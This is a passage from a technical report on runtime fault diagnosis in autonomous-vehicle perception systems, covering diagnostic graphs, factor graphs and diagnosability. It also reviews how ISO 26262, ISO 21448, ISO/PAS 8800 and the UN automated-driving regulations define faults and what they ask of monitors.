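|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 97.02% | 9.75% | 77.8% |
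| Camera only | 1.98% | 90.5% | 14.7% |
| Lidar only | 0.98% | 90.5% | 7.3% |
| Camera and lidar | 0.02% | 99% | 0.2% |

The most likely explanation is still a false alarm, at about 78 per cent, because faults are so rare. But a 22 per cent chance that one of the car's obstacle lists is wrong may still be a good reason to slow down, and choosing the most probable explanation ignores how serious each mistake would be. Antonante and colleagues left a measure of risk to later work.

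Adding tests quickly changes these probabilities. A radar detector with a 1 per cent fault rate can be compared with the other two detectors in the same way. If both tests that involve the camera fail and the test between lidar and radar passes, the probability that only the camera is faulty rises to 63 per cent and the probability of no fault falls to 36 per cent.

A factor graph does this calculation for a whole diagnostic graph. It scores every combination of active and inactive failure modes by multiplying together the probability of each test result and the probabilities from the a priori relations. The method then selects the combination with the highest score. Apollo's sixteen failure modes allow 65,536 combinations, and each further failure mode doubles the number, so Antonante and colleagues used belief propagation, which is faster. It finds the best combination if the graph has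 no loops and usually finds a good one otherwise.

Using a factor graph requires everything that the smallest-explanation method requires, plus the detection, false-alarm and fault probabilities. Antonante and colleagues learned these probabilities from examples in which they knew which failure modes were active. Their simulator supplied the true position of every obstacle, but on a real road somebody would have to determine it.

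Using probabilities does not stop the monitor from misdiagnosing the case of the deer. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss it, the two tests involving the radar fail and the third passes. With the numbers above, the probability of no fault is then 53 per cent, that of a radar fault is 46 per cent, and that of the true explanation, that the camera and lidar are both at fault, is about 0.01 per cent. Two assumptions produce this error. The priors treat the two misses as independent, which makes a double miss very improbable. Noisy-OR also makes the test comparing camera and lidar more likely to fail when both lists are wrong, but two lists that omit the same deer agree, so the test passes.

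Engineers can correct both assumptions, because a factor graph can represent any probabilistic relation. Suppose that half of all lidar misses coincide with a camera miss, and that in those cases the two lists agree as often as when both are right. The probability of the true explanation then rises from 0.01 to about 19 per cent. A radar fault is still more probable, at 37 per cent, but a sensible designer would no longer make the car ignore the radar. The improvement comes entirely from knowing in advance how often the two detectors fail together.

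### A learned explanation

The third method leaves more of this to training. It uses a graph neural network, which is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. Antonante and colleagues built a graph with one node for each failure mode and one for each test result, and connected each test result to the failure modes in its scope. A test node starts with the test's result, pass or fail, and a failure-mode node starts with the frequency of that failure in the training data. In each round, the network updates every node from its own numbers and those of its neighbours, using formulas learned in training. It then labels each failure mode active or inactive.

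Engineers who use this method must know which failure modes and tests belong in the graph, but they need not choose a test model or estimate any false-alarm rates. They do need labelled examples, and Antonante and colleagues trained their networks on 1,320 from the simulator. If the examples include enough cases in which the camera and lidar detectors fail together, a network could perhaps learn that pattern without anyone specifying it. The result is harder for a regulator to examine, because the weights of a trained network lack the plain meaning of, say, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which an engineer can measure and dispute.

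Nearly all the versions of the three methods that Antonante and colleagues tried took less than five milliseconds, so computing time should not be the basis for choosing between them. In their simulations, the factor graph identified faulty outputs most accurately.

The factor graph and the neural network both depend on examples of relevant faults, which are scarce. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that public datasets concentrate on bad weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. They released a toolkit of 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, at four levels of severity, and label every affected frame. A developer could use it to train a monitor to recognize a cracked lens or a misaligned radar, but a monitor that recognizes artificial faults might still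 miss real ones.

### From a faulty output to a faulty module

To infer a faulty module from tests on outputs, one needs an a priori relation between module failures and output failures. Antonante and colleagues used a crude one in the Apollo experiments, counting a module as failing if and only if its output had an active failure mode. If the lidar detector puts a cyclist in the wrong lane and fusion adopts that position, both modules count as faulty, even though the error began in the detector. A designer who used such statistics to decide what to repair might spend months on a fusion module that was working properly.

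The framework can distinguish a module that makes an error from one that passes it on. In a smaller example with two detectors and a fusion module, Antonante and colleagues assume that fusion does not necessarily fail when its inputs are wrong. Comparisons between finished lists cannot make this distinction. To use the assumption, engineers would need tests that compare a module's output with its inputs, such as whether a fused position is close to any of the detectors' positions.

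Investigators can do more when they work from recordings after a failure. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, software that diagnoses simulated drives in Apollo that ended in a collision, a traffic violation or an unfinished task. HINT lines up the outputs of all the modules in time and uses language models to propose which module was responsible. It then checks each proposal against the recording and classifies any abnormal behaviour in a module as the source of the failure, an effect of an earlier error, a reaction that compensated for one, or an unrelated anomaly.

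Zheng and colleagues describe a real bug that made an Apollo car stay behind a nearly stationary vehicle it had room to overtake. The planning module responded reasonably to a predicted path that would have blocked the manoeuvre, but the path was wrong because a filter in the prediction module had discarded valid alternatives. A rule that attributes the fault to the last module to behave oddly would have wrongly identified the planning module.

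HINT's approach resembles what Exponent's engineers did by hand for the San Francisco collision, when they separated the inaccurate track from the mistaken finding of a side impact. But HINT starts from a failure that has already happened and can use the simulated scene to check what was really on the road, while a monitor in a moving car has neither advantage. HINT also relies on the judgement of language models, so it has no mathematical guarantee.

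### How many faults the tests can identify

Guarantees are possible for the smallest-explanation method if engineers can be sure of their tests. These guarantees depend on diagnosability. A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome is always enough to identify exactly which failure modes are active, as long as no more than κ are. Equivalently, no two different sets of up to κ active failure modes can produce the same syndrome.

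The idea comes from computer maintenance. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a machine whose units test one another. A working unit always gives correct results when it tests another, but a faulty unit's results may be right or wrong. An observer outside the machine collects all the results and decides which units are faulty (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022, *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*).

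Preparata and colleagues used five units in a ring as their example. Unit 1 tests unit 2, unit 2 tests unit 3, and so on until unit 5 tests unit 1.

| Test | Only unit 1 is faulty | Units 1 and 2 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tests 1 | Fail | Fail |
| 1 tests 2 | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| 2 tests 3 | Pass | Pass or fail |
| 3 tests 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 tests 5 | Pass | Pass |

If the observer knows that at most one unit is faulty, the ring of tests is enough to identify it. The faulty unit is the one that fails after three passes in a row around the ring. If two units may be faulty, the results can be ambiguous. Suppose that unit 5 fails unit 1, unit 1 fails unit 2, and the other three tests pass. Unit 1 could be the only faulty unit and have given a wrong result for unit 2, or units 1 and 2 could both be faulty, with unit 2 happening to give the right result for unit 3. Both cases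 produce the same test results, so the ring is only 1-diagnosable.

Unit 1 is faulty in both explanations, however. Preparata and colleagues showed that with up to two faults, the tests in the ring always identify at least one faulty unit, which a technician can replace before testing again. A developer can similarly repair one module, replay the recording and look for the next fault, but a detector can't be replaced while the car is in traffic. A set of tests may therefore be good enough for development but not for driving.

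Preparata and colleagues also proved two general requirements for identifying up to *t* faulty units at once:

- The machine must have at least 2*t* + 1 units. With only 2*t*, half could be sound and half faulty, and each half could pass its own members and fail all the others. Nothing in the results would then show which half was sound.
- At least *t* other units must test each unit. With fewer, all the testers of some unit could be faulty, and nobody would have a reliable result for it.

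Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these requirements are also sufficient if no two units test each other, and they found the full conditions for machines in which some do. Antonante and colleagues carried those conditions over to diagnostic graphs in which every test follows the Weak-OR model and has exactly two failure modes in its scope. A graph with *N* failure modes is κ-diagnosable if:

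1. *N* is at least 2κ + 1;
2. each failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests;
3. for every whole number *q* from 0 to κ − 1, each group of *N* − 2κ + *q* failure modes shares tests with more than *q* failure modes outside the group.

The three-sensor car meets these conditions for κ = 1, which is why the method finds a fault in the camera alone. It cannot meet them for κ = 2, because that would require five failure modes and it has three. When the camera and lidar detectors both miss the deer, the monitor's guarantee no longer applies, and the syndrome cannot be used to detect this.

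The third condition rules out systems in which a large group of modules tests too few of the others. Antonante and colleagues (2020) applied the original version, in which modules test one another, to the eleven modules that estimate a car's position. At least two others tested each module, so the first two conditions would have allowed two faults. But eight of the modules tested only one of the remaining three, the module that merges the estimates. If that module and one of the other two were faulty, no reliable test result would show which of those other two it was. The system was therefore only 1-diagnosable. Engineers can run this analysis on a design before building anything to see where another test would help most.

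For Apollo, Antonante and colleagues found a diagnosability of 5 with OR tests, 3 with Weak-OR tests and 0 with Weaker-OR tests. The first two figures count failure modes, so the number of faulty detectors the tests are guaranteed to identify is smaller. If the camera list omits a pedestrian, two failure modes are active, one for the output and one for the module. If the lidar list omits the pedestrian too, four are active. That exceeds the Weak-OR limit of 3, so in practice the Weak-OR guarantee covers one faulty module at a time. In this example, the camera and lidar lists agree with each other but disagree with the radar and fused lists, and the tests cannot show which pair is right.

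The value is zero because a Weaker-OR test may pass no matter what is wrong, so a system with a single fault can produce the same syndrome as a fault-free one, with every test passing. Antonante and colleagues used the Weaker-OR model when they ran the smallest-explanation method on Apollo, and they describe it as the easiest to implement. The guarantee therefore does not hold under the assumption that best fits real tests. In its place, they offer a statistical bound on the expected number of mistakes. This bound depends on how well the test data represent real driving conditions.

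### What tests over time add

A monitor can also compare outputs from different moments. An obstacle should not vanish while it is still within a sensor's range, and a car's estimated position should not jump. Antonante and colleagues cite a rule that an object classified as a cyclist with probability above 0.7 must remain classified as a cyclist, with probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. A similar test would probably have failed repeatedly in Tempe, where the system kept changing its classification of the woman. Those failures would have pointed to the classification as the problem, without a second sensor.

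To include tests over time, engineers stack the diagnostic graphs for several moments and add tests that connect them. Antonante and colleagues proved that the stacked graph is at least as diagnosable as the least diagnosable graph in it. In an example from their 2020 paper, three modules that publish results a hundred times a second form a 1-diagnosable graph at any instant. When tests over time link three successive snapshots, which cover 0.02 seconds, the stacked graph is 3-diagnosable.

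Each module counts once per snapshot, so a module that is wrong in all three snapshots uses up all three permitted faults. Tests over time are therefore most useful against errors that come and go. When low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera for two seconds, every camera list in that period omits her, so the lists are consistent with one another. A test over time might fail when she first disappears, but not if the glare was there before she came into view.

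The proof also covers only what the tests guarantee, so actual results can get worse. On Apollo, the smallest-explanation method became slightly less accurate when Antonante and colleagues stacked two snapshots.

### Where the guarantees stop

Common-cause faults are the most serious limit, because comparison works only if wrong outputs differ from right ones and from each other. Possenti and colleagues describe how fog reduces contrast in camera images and scatters lidar pulses, while radar is largely unaffected. In a car with one of each sensor, two of the three therefore fail in fog, and trusting the majority would be a mistake. Adding a second camera would increase the number of tests and, in theory, the diagnosability, but in fog it would produce the same error as the first. The conditions for diagnosability consider how many tests there are and what each one covers, but not whether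 the same fog could affect everything in a test's scope.

A diagnostic graph also contains only the failure modes that somebody listed. Antonante and colleagues do not regard this as restrictive, because engineers can find failure modes through a hazard analysis and can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to any module. This is only a partial answer, because the added node does nothing unless some test has it in its scope, and nobody can measure how often a test detects a failure that nobody has described. The node lets the monitor attribute an unexplained disagreement to an unknown failure, but the monitor still cannot detect an unforeseen error that causes no disagreement.

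Comparison also requires at least two sensors that cover the same place. Antonante and colleagues encountered this limit in a simulation in which a deer crossed in front of an Apollo car. At first the deer was within range of the camera and the radar but not the lidar. The camera detector missed it and the radar detector found it, so the test comparing them failed, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera's misdetection. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so no test failed, and the alarm stopped while the deer was still in front of the car. The alarm returned when the deer re-entered the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest a better test, which would take into account that an obstacle probably still exists after it leaves a sensor's view.

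Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, object that diagnostic graphs depend on redundant sensors, which can be costly. The Apollo tests do depend on them, but the lidar motion example needs only one sensor, so the objection is overstated as a general criticism. They instead predict the test results that each possible fault would produce and compare these predictions with the actual results. For example, a robot that knows roughly where it is can predict how many landmarks its camera should detect. If it detects far fewer, a damaged sensor may explain the shortfall better than a featureless surface does. The robot can also turn to a position from which the two explanations predict different results. They demonstrated this with a simulated space robot navigating by camera.

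The method removes the need for a second sensor, but engineers must measure in advance how the tests behave under every listed fault. The mathematics assumes only one fault at a time, so it does not cover two simultaneous misses in fog. A car in traffic also has far less freedom than a spacecraft to turn for a better view.

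## What safety standards mean by a fault and ask of monitors

Safety standards classify failures by cause, whereas a diagnostic graph treats every wrong output as a failure, whatever its cause. When a system misses a pedestrian, which standard applies can depend on why the system missed the pedestrian.

Suppose a driverless car is heading west shortly before sunset when a woman steps off the kerb. The sun behind her is so bright that the camera image shows almost nothing where she stands. The camera is intact and the software runs as its programmers intended, but the network's list of obstacles doesn't include her. Researchers who study monitoring would call this a fault, though it probably isn't one under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics.

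### ISO 26262: equipment that malfunctions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote ISO 26262 for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", as quoted in *ISO 26262 Definitions* by the engineering-software company Ansys. An item is a system that performs a vehicle function, such as emergency braking, and an element is any part of it.

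According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), faults lead to errors and errors lead to failures, and the failure of a component is a fault of the item that contains it. Random hardware faults occur when a physical part, such as a transistor in the camera's processor, breaks down. Systematic faults come from problems in design or specification. All software faults are systematic. One example is a programming mistake that deletes detections near the edge of the image.

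Low sun fits neither category easily, because no part has broken and the code contains no mistake. ISO also states that Part 10 "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", or how well electrical and electronic systems perform when they work as specified.

ISO 26262 covers only departures from the intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. It therefore does not cover a detector that works as intended but cannot cope with the sun. An engineer could still call that bad design, and therefore a systematic fault, and ISO (2022) acknowledges in a companion standard, ISO 21448, that such limits could be read this way. ISO drew the boundary mainly to divide the work between the two standards, and it does not settle whether the detector is good enough.

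*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2018) gives the example of a monitor that compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5°C or more as a fault, and switches the system to a safe state. The monitor does not need to identify which sensor is wrong, because the safe state is the same either way. It would need to if the system had to keep operating on the remaining sensor, as a driverless car in traffic often must.

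ISO uses the same example to show how comparison can fail. If both sensors drift together and stay within 5°C of each other, the system does not detect the drift. ISO calls this a common mode failure, a kind of common cause failure in which several elements fail in the same way. The camera and lidar detectors that both missed the deer also failed this way, although neither had a fault in the standard's sense.

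ISO 26262 also ranks safety requirements on four levels, from A to D, with D the most stringent. A developer may assign a requirement to two redundant elements and lower the level for each, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. To apply this reasoning to camera and lidar detectors, a developer should show that low sun, fog or shared training data will not make both miss the same people.

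Redundancy can also protect against the wrong error. ISO's airbag example has two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, and the airbag inflates only if both circuits close. This makes inflation without a crash less likely. The fusion rule that ignored the man in dark, wet clothes worked the same way.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, but ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on drafts of the next edition in October 2026. The safety-testing company UL Solutions, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), predicted a 2027 release and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects to update. But the new draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still excludes nominal performance, so the case of the woman in low sun will probably remain outside the standard.

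### Why diagnostic coverage does not fit a learned detector

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 rate a hardware monitor by its diagnostic coverage. *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations*, a glossary from the chip-technology company Arteris, defines this as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the system detects. For example, if a camera's processor fails 100 times in a billion hours of operation and built-in checks catch 99 of those failures, the diagnostic coverage is 99 per cent.

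This works because engineers can use tests and service records to estimate how often physical parts break. They can also list the main ways a memory cell or wire fails and simulate each one to see whether the checks detect it. ISO 26262 therefore sets its probabilistic targets for random hardware failures.

A learned detector that misses a woman with the sun behind her has no comparable failure rate. Given the same image, it will normally make the same mistake again, and so will every other car that runs the same network. On an overcast day it may miss nobody. Its average failure rate therefore depends on where and when the fleet drives.

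A monitor's coverage of such misses would also depend on driving conditions. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of the camera's misses in ordinary daylight but only 40 per cent in low sun, because the glare also disturbs the lidar. If 5 per cent of all misses happen in low sun, the monitor catches 96 per cent overall. If the company moves the cars to a winter commuter route where half of the misses happen in low sun, coverage falls to about 70 per cent with the same detector and monitor. Hardware coverage also depends on the mix of failures, but that mix varies much less from one route to another.

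To calculate the figure, engineers must count the misses that the monitor did not catch, so they need to know who was actually on the road. ISO notes that a complete and objective description of a scene is possible only in simulation. People can label recorded drives by hand, but the labels cover only the conditions that the company recorded, and a labeller may also miss the woman in the glare.

A second copy of the detector would not help, just as a second camera does not help in fog. The chip manufacturer Microchip warns in *Abbreviations and Definitions* that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures.

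A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 99 per cent diagnostic coverage for a chip even if nothing in the car detects when perception misses a pedestrian because of glare. For perception, the detection probability that Antonante and colleagues use in their factor graph is more useful. Developers should report it separately for conditions such as low sun, fog and night, along with the number of test cases used to estimate each value.

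### ISO 21448: a limit and the condition that triggers it

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that remain when a system is free of the faults in ISO 26262. Its counterpart to a fault is a functional insufficiency, of which there are two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability", such as a sensor's limited range. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that leaves the system unable to handle something, such as an uncommon road sign. Either kind counts only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse, when a triggering condition activates it.

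The camera's inability to record detail against a very bright background is a performance insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. The resulting list, which omits the woman, is what ISO calls an output insufficiency. If the car relies on the camera alone to brake for pedestrians, the camera has a single-point functional insufficiency, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the lidar could also have made the car brake, the insufficiency is multiple-point, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with an insufficiency in another element.

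These terms match the diagnostic graph fairly well, since an output insufficiency resembles a failing output and a functional insufficiency resembles its source in a module. But the camera's limitation is always present, even at noon, while a failure mode in a diagnostic graph is active only when something is wrong. The research definition is also broader than ISO's. If a detector mistakes a distant litter bin for a bollard in a way that could never affect the car's driving, Antonante and colleagues would count a misclassification, but ISO would not count a functional insufficiency.

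The woman could be missing from the list for several other reasons, each with its own classification.

| Why the camera list omits her | Classification | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A transistor in the processor breaks | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| A programming mistake deletes her from the list | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| Glare hides her outline | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
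| Nobody specified that the detector must work in low sun | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
| The training data showed too few people in low sun | Functional insufficiency of an AI element | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| An attacker altered the network | Cybersecurity attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The obstacle list is the same in every row, so an engineer cannot choose the right standard from the output alone. Someone has to find out where the error arose, and often why, before deciding whether to replace a chip, correct the code or collect more images. During development, the standards therefore depend on fairly detailed fault identification. ISO includes identifying functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions among the activities for this standard.

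ISO defines fallback as a response to a failure, to a detected functional insufficiency or to the detection of "potentially hazardous behaviour". A car on the road that detects only a disagreement between its camera and lidar lists could therefore begin a safe stop without establishing which list is wrong. If both detectors missed the same object, the lists would not show a disagreement over it, and the car would have no trigger to stop.

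The remedies in ISO 21448 include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing control to the driver, if there is one. For low sun, a developer could fit a camera that handles a wider range of brightness, or keep the car off westbound roads before sunset.

The 2022 edition also added a clause on what developers do once customers are using the system, including observing it and resolving safety issues. ISO gives monitoring incidents in the field as an example. Incident reports alone would probably miss many silent errors, because a car that fails to detect a woman on the kerb but passes her safely generates no incident report. Developers would have to search ordinary recordings for such cases.

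Antonante and colleagues wrote in 2022 that ISO 26262 and the earlier version of ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) were designed for vehicles under human supervision. This criticism no longer applies to ISO 21448, because its 2022 edition covers driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. That edition remains in force. The next edition was still a working draft in July 2026, so it probably won't be published soon.

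### AI components, whole driving systems and safety cases

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both earlier standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". The list without the woman is again an output insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 also provides a causal model that engineers can use to trace such an output to its root causes and derive safety requirements. For example, if the cause was too few training images with low sun, the developer could set a requirement for the dataset.

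The specification's clause on measures during operation covers technical safety measures, the collection of field data, and the retraining, revalidation and reapproval of a network. An annex describes architectural measures, and in ISO's August 2024 draft it covered redundancy, out-of-distribution data and monitoring of a changing environment. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance without setting requirements.

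ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism. The graph neural network that Antonante and colleagues trained to identify faults would therefore need its own safety argument if a company relied on it in a car. Its training examples might lack scenes with low sun, just as the detector's did. A monitor that searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the evidence does not have this weakness, so it could be easier to justify in a safety argument even if it is less accurate.

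ISO plans to replace the 2024 specification, which is still current, with a series of full standards. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary. The proposed scope refers simply to "AI errors". If the final definition is broad, it could bring the standard's language closer to what researchers mean by a fault.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers automated driving systems as a whole. ISO places the analysis of hazards and risks at this vehicle level, outside the AI specification. Engineers first consider what happens if the car does not brake for a person, and can then work out from that what perception has to achieve. One annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies the AI guidance to automated driving, so the camera's miss would presumably be an output insufficiency here too, though whether the miss is dangerous depends on what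 the rest of the car does.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, is based on the safety case. Antonante and colleagues describe it as a standard for Levels 4 and 5 that requires comprehensive evidence of safety but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. In the safety case, a missed pedestrian in low sun would count against any claim that the car detects pedestrians in all the lighting conditions of its operational design domain. The developer could use module-level fault identification to support such a claim, but on this description it could also rely on other evidence.

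### Writing a requirement that a detector can break

An engineer can say that a detector breached its requirement in low sun only if the requirement covers low sun. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to write such requirements. In its example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions, under a stated set of conditions.

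To define the conditions, they list 22 things that can degrade a camera image, including misalignment, scratches and too much light. They sort these into five types and count the possible combinations within each type, leaving out contradictory ones. This gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. But real problems can combine types, as when low sun, an environmental factor, shines through a lens scratched by use. Combining all five types would give more than 80 million situations, before counting different roads or pedestrians.

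Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work. Their sample requirement also allows no misses, though no real detector finds every pedestrian, so a developer would have to add and justify a permitted miss rate. That is probably harder than listing the conditions.

In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied what happens to such requirements in industry. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers online, for about an hour each. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11, including Volvo, Aptiv and Cruise. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and reached a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

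Their main finding is that perception systems change faster than the documents that describe them. They call the result "requirements debt", a growing stock of requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date. For instance, after engineers retrain a network, the written requirement may no longer describe what it does. If they fit a better lidar but postpone recalibrating the fusion software, the software may combine the data incorrectly. Safety analyses can also become outdated. One software engineer said that as tools and methods change, "the risk analysis will give different scores".

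Interviewees also described different ways to judge a detector. A solution architect said engineers calculate accuracy in every scenario and then "take the worst scenario". A machine-learning engineer would accept a decline in performance if it was "justified by an improvement somewhere else". Under the second approach, a company could release a network that misses more people in low sun because it finds many more at night. This might well save lives overall, but the company would have changed what it requires in low sun, and it should record that decision.

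Outdated requirements make it harder to identify the fault after a crash. If the requirement describes an earlier version of the network, investigators cannot use it to decide whether the detector performed worse than required or the fusion software was designed to rely on better performance than the detector was required to deliver. Saeeda and Abraham similarly argue that poor traceability hinders analysis after an incident.

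Their study is better evidence of what engineers worry about than of how common or dangerous the problem is. The sample was small and mostly from the Swedish car industry, and they did not measure effects on safety. The printed quotations do not always support the findings. For example, to illustrate the drift between requirements and behaviour, they quote a researcher who says only that perception must track objects and predict where they will go. They also wrongly describe ISO 21448 as covering functional safety "in non-critical situations", when the standard is entirely about hazardous situations.

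### Process and performance

Critics often say that these standards prescribe how a company should work but not how well its cars must detect people. Antonante and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 offers only high-level considerations on good development practice. ISO says that some parts of ISO 26262 "can therefore be seen as process requirements". ISO 21448 gives one accident per "X km" as an example of an acceptable level of risk, and the developer has to supply X. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and release detectors, one of which misses people in low sun ten times as often as the other.

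ISO answers part of this criticism in ISO/PAS 8800. It argues that uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for either the process or the product. It therefore asks each project to make its own argument that the AI is safe. This is reasonable for a single module, because a fixed miss rate for camera detectors could be too strict for a car with an excellent lidar and too lenient for one with only cameras.

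Antonante and colleagues note that testing the whole car's performance by statistical comparison with human drivers would take billions of miles, and that developers would have to repeat the comparison after every software update. A good process can catch hazards before any crashes occur. In Tempe, for example, such a process could have turned what Uber's operators knew about pedestrians into a software requirement.

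These are good reasons to let developers choose the numbers, but they do not justify keeping the numbers from a regulator. A company that follows ISO 21448 has to specify acceptance criteria anyway, so it could submit them along with the detector's measured miss rate in low sun. The regulator should also ask which software version the company tested, because the interviews suggest that a complete set of documents may describe a network no longer in the car.

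## What approval and reporting rules require

Safety standards are mostly voluntary, so a company that never finds out which module failed may not be breaking any law. Legislators and vehicle authorities could require companies to identify the failed module. They could also require less, such as that a car drives safely overall, or that it detects and responds to its own faults.

The main approval rules require safe behaviour and some also require fault detection, but they do not appear to require a general ability to identify faulty modules. The earlier example of the woman who steps off the kerb in low sun shows the difference. If the camera list omits her and the car passes within half a metre without slowing, the car has driven dangerously, whatever the reason. If no monitor raised an alarm, it has also failed to detect its own fault. To identify the fault, the company would have to establish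 that the camera detector missed her, and preferably that glare was the cause. Some authorities do want an account of the cause once something has gone wrong.

### Two UN texts with different legal force

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which both cover automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that governments developed them in parallel so that the technical requirements would match.

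Countries needed two texts because they supervise carmakers differently. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without such approvals, including the United States.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and they have six months from that date to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 in every member country that has neither objected nor chosen to delay it.

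The global regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member should begin a process to adopt some or all of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the World Forum its reasons in writing.

### What a manufacturer has to show

In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass or fail criteria. Neither text consists mainly of driving tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules and summarises their drafting documents, includes the report of that session in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

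The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets each manufacturer explain how it determines that level of safety, and treats no method as better than another. A manufacturer might model how quickly an attentive driver would brake, or start from a list of behaviours expected of good drivers.

The choice affects the case of the woman in low sun, because glare blinds human drivers too. A careful driver who cannot see the road ahead slows down, but a camera detector that returns an empty list gives the car no signal to slow down. A demanding version of the comparison would therefore require the car to detect when it cannot see.

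*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. The safety case has to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An authority may question whether a simulator or test track was suitable, and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. It could therefore ask how the manufacturer knows that the detector works in low sun. Module-level evidence would be a good answer, but the manufacturer could also offer results from repeated tests of the whole car in those conditions.

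The safety management requirements apply to the company. Under the proposed guidance, the approving authority would check that the manufacturer's safety policy sets out its principles, who is responsible for safety and how staff take part. Uber's 2018 test programme had no formal safety plan, so it would have failed this check even without an examination of its classifier. This part of the UN rules most closely addresses what the NTSB criticised after the Tempe crash.

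An authority may still struggle to enforce some of the requirements. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

### Faults and fallback

Regulation 185 has a paragraph on "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives these words no separate meanings. Together they cover any failure in the system's ability to perform the driving task within its operational design domain. They include warning signals from the vehicle's other systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning (perhaps a tyre losing air), and faults in the driving system itself.

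This definition is wide enough to include the woman in low sun, provided the operational design domain includes sunny evenings, because the system cannot perform the driving task there even though no part has broken. On that reading, the UN's use of "fault" is closer to the research literature's than to ISO 26262's. A manufacturer might reply that a system that misses one pedestrian is performing poorly but can still drive. The guidance's examples give this reply some support, since they sound more like breakdowns than mistakes.

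A car can respond to a fault in its own driving system only if it detects the fault, so the paragraph in effect requires fault detection. The guidance does not require the car to identify the module responsible. For most purposes, the car only has to determine whether it can still drive safely. If it can't, it falls back to what the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition, usually a safe stop.

The rules are less settled on how much information a car must have before it falls back to a stop. In another paper from September 2026, the United Kingdom listed collisions, faults, remote shutdown, departure from the operational design domain and a failed handover to a person as reasons for such a stop. It also raised questions about how to assess the risk of stopping and whether the system may be used again afterwards. A car that stopped because a lidar failed should presumably stay out of service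 until someone repairs it. A car that stopped because of fog could resume when the fog cleared, but only if the car or its operator can distinguish the two causes.

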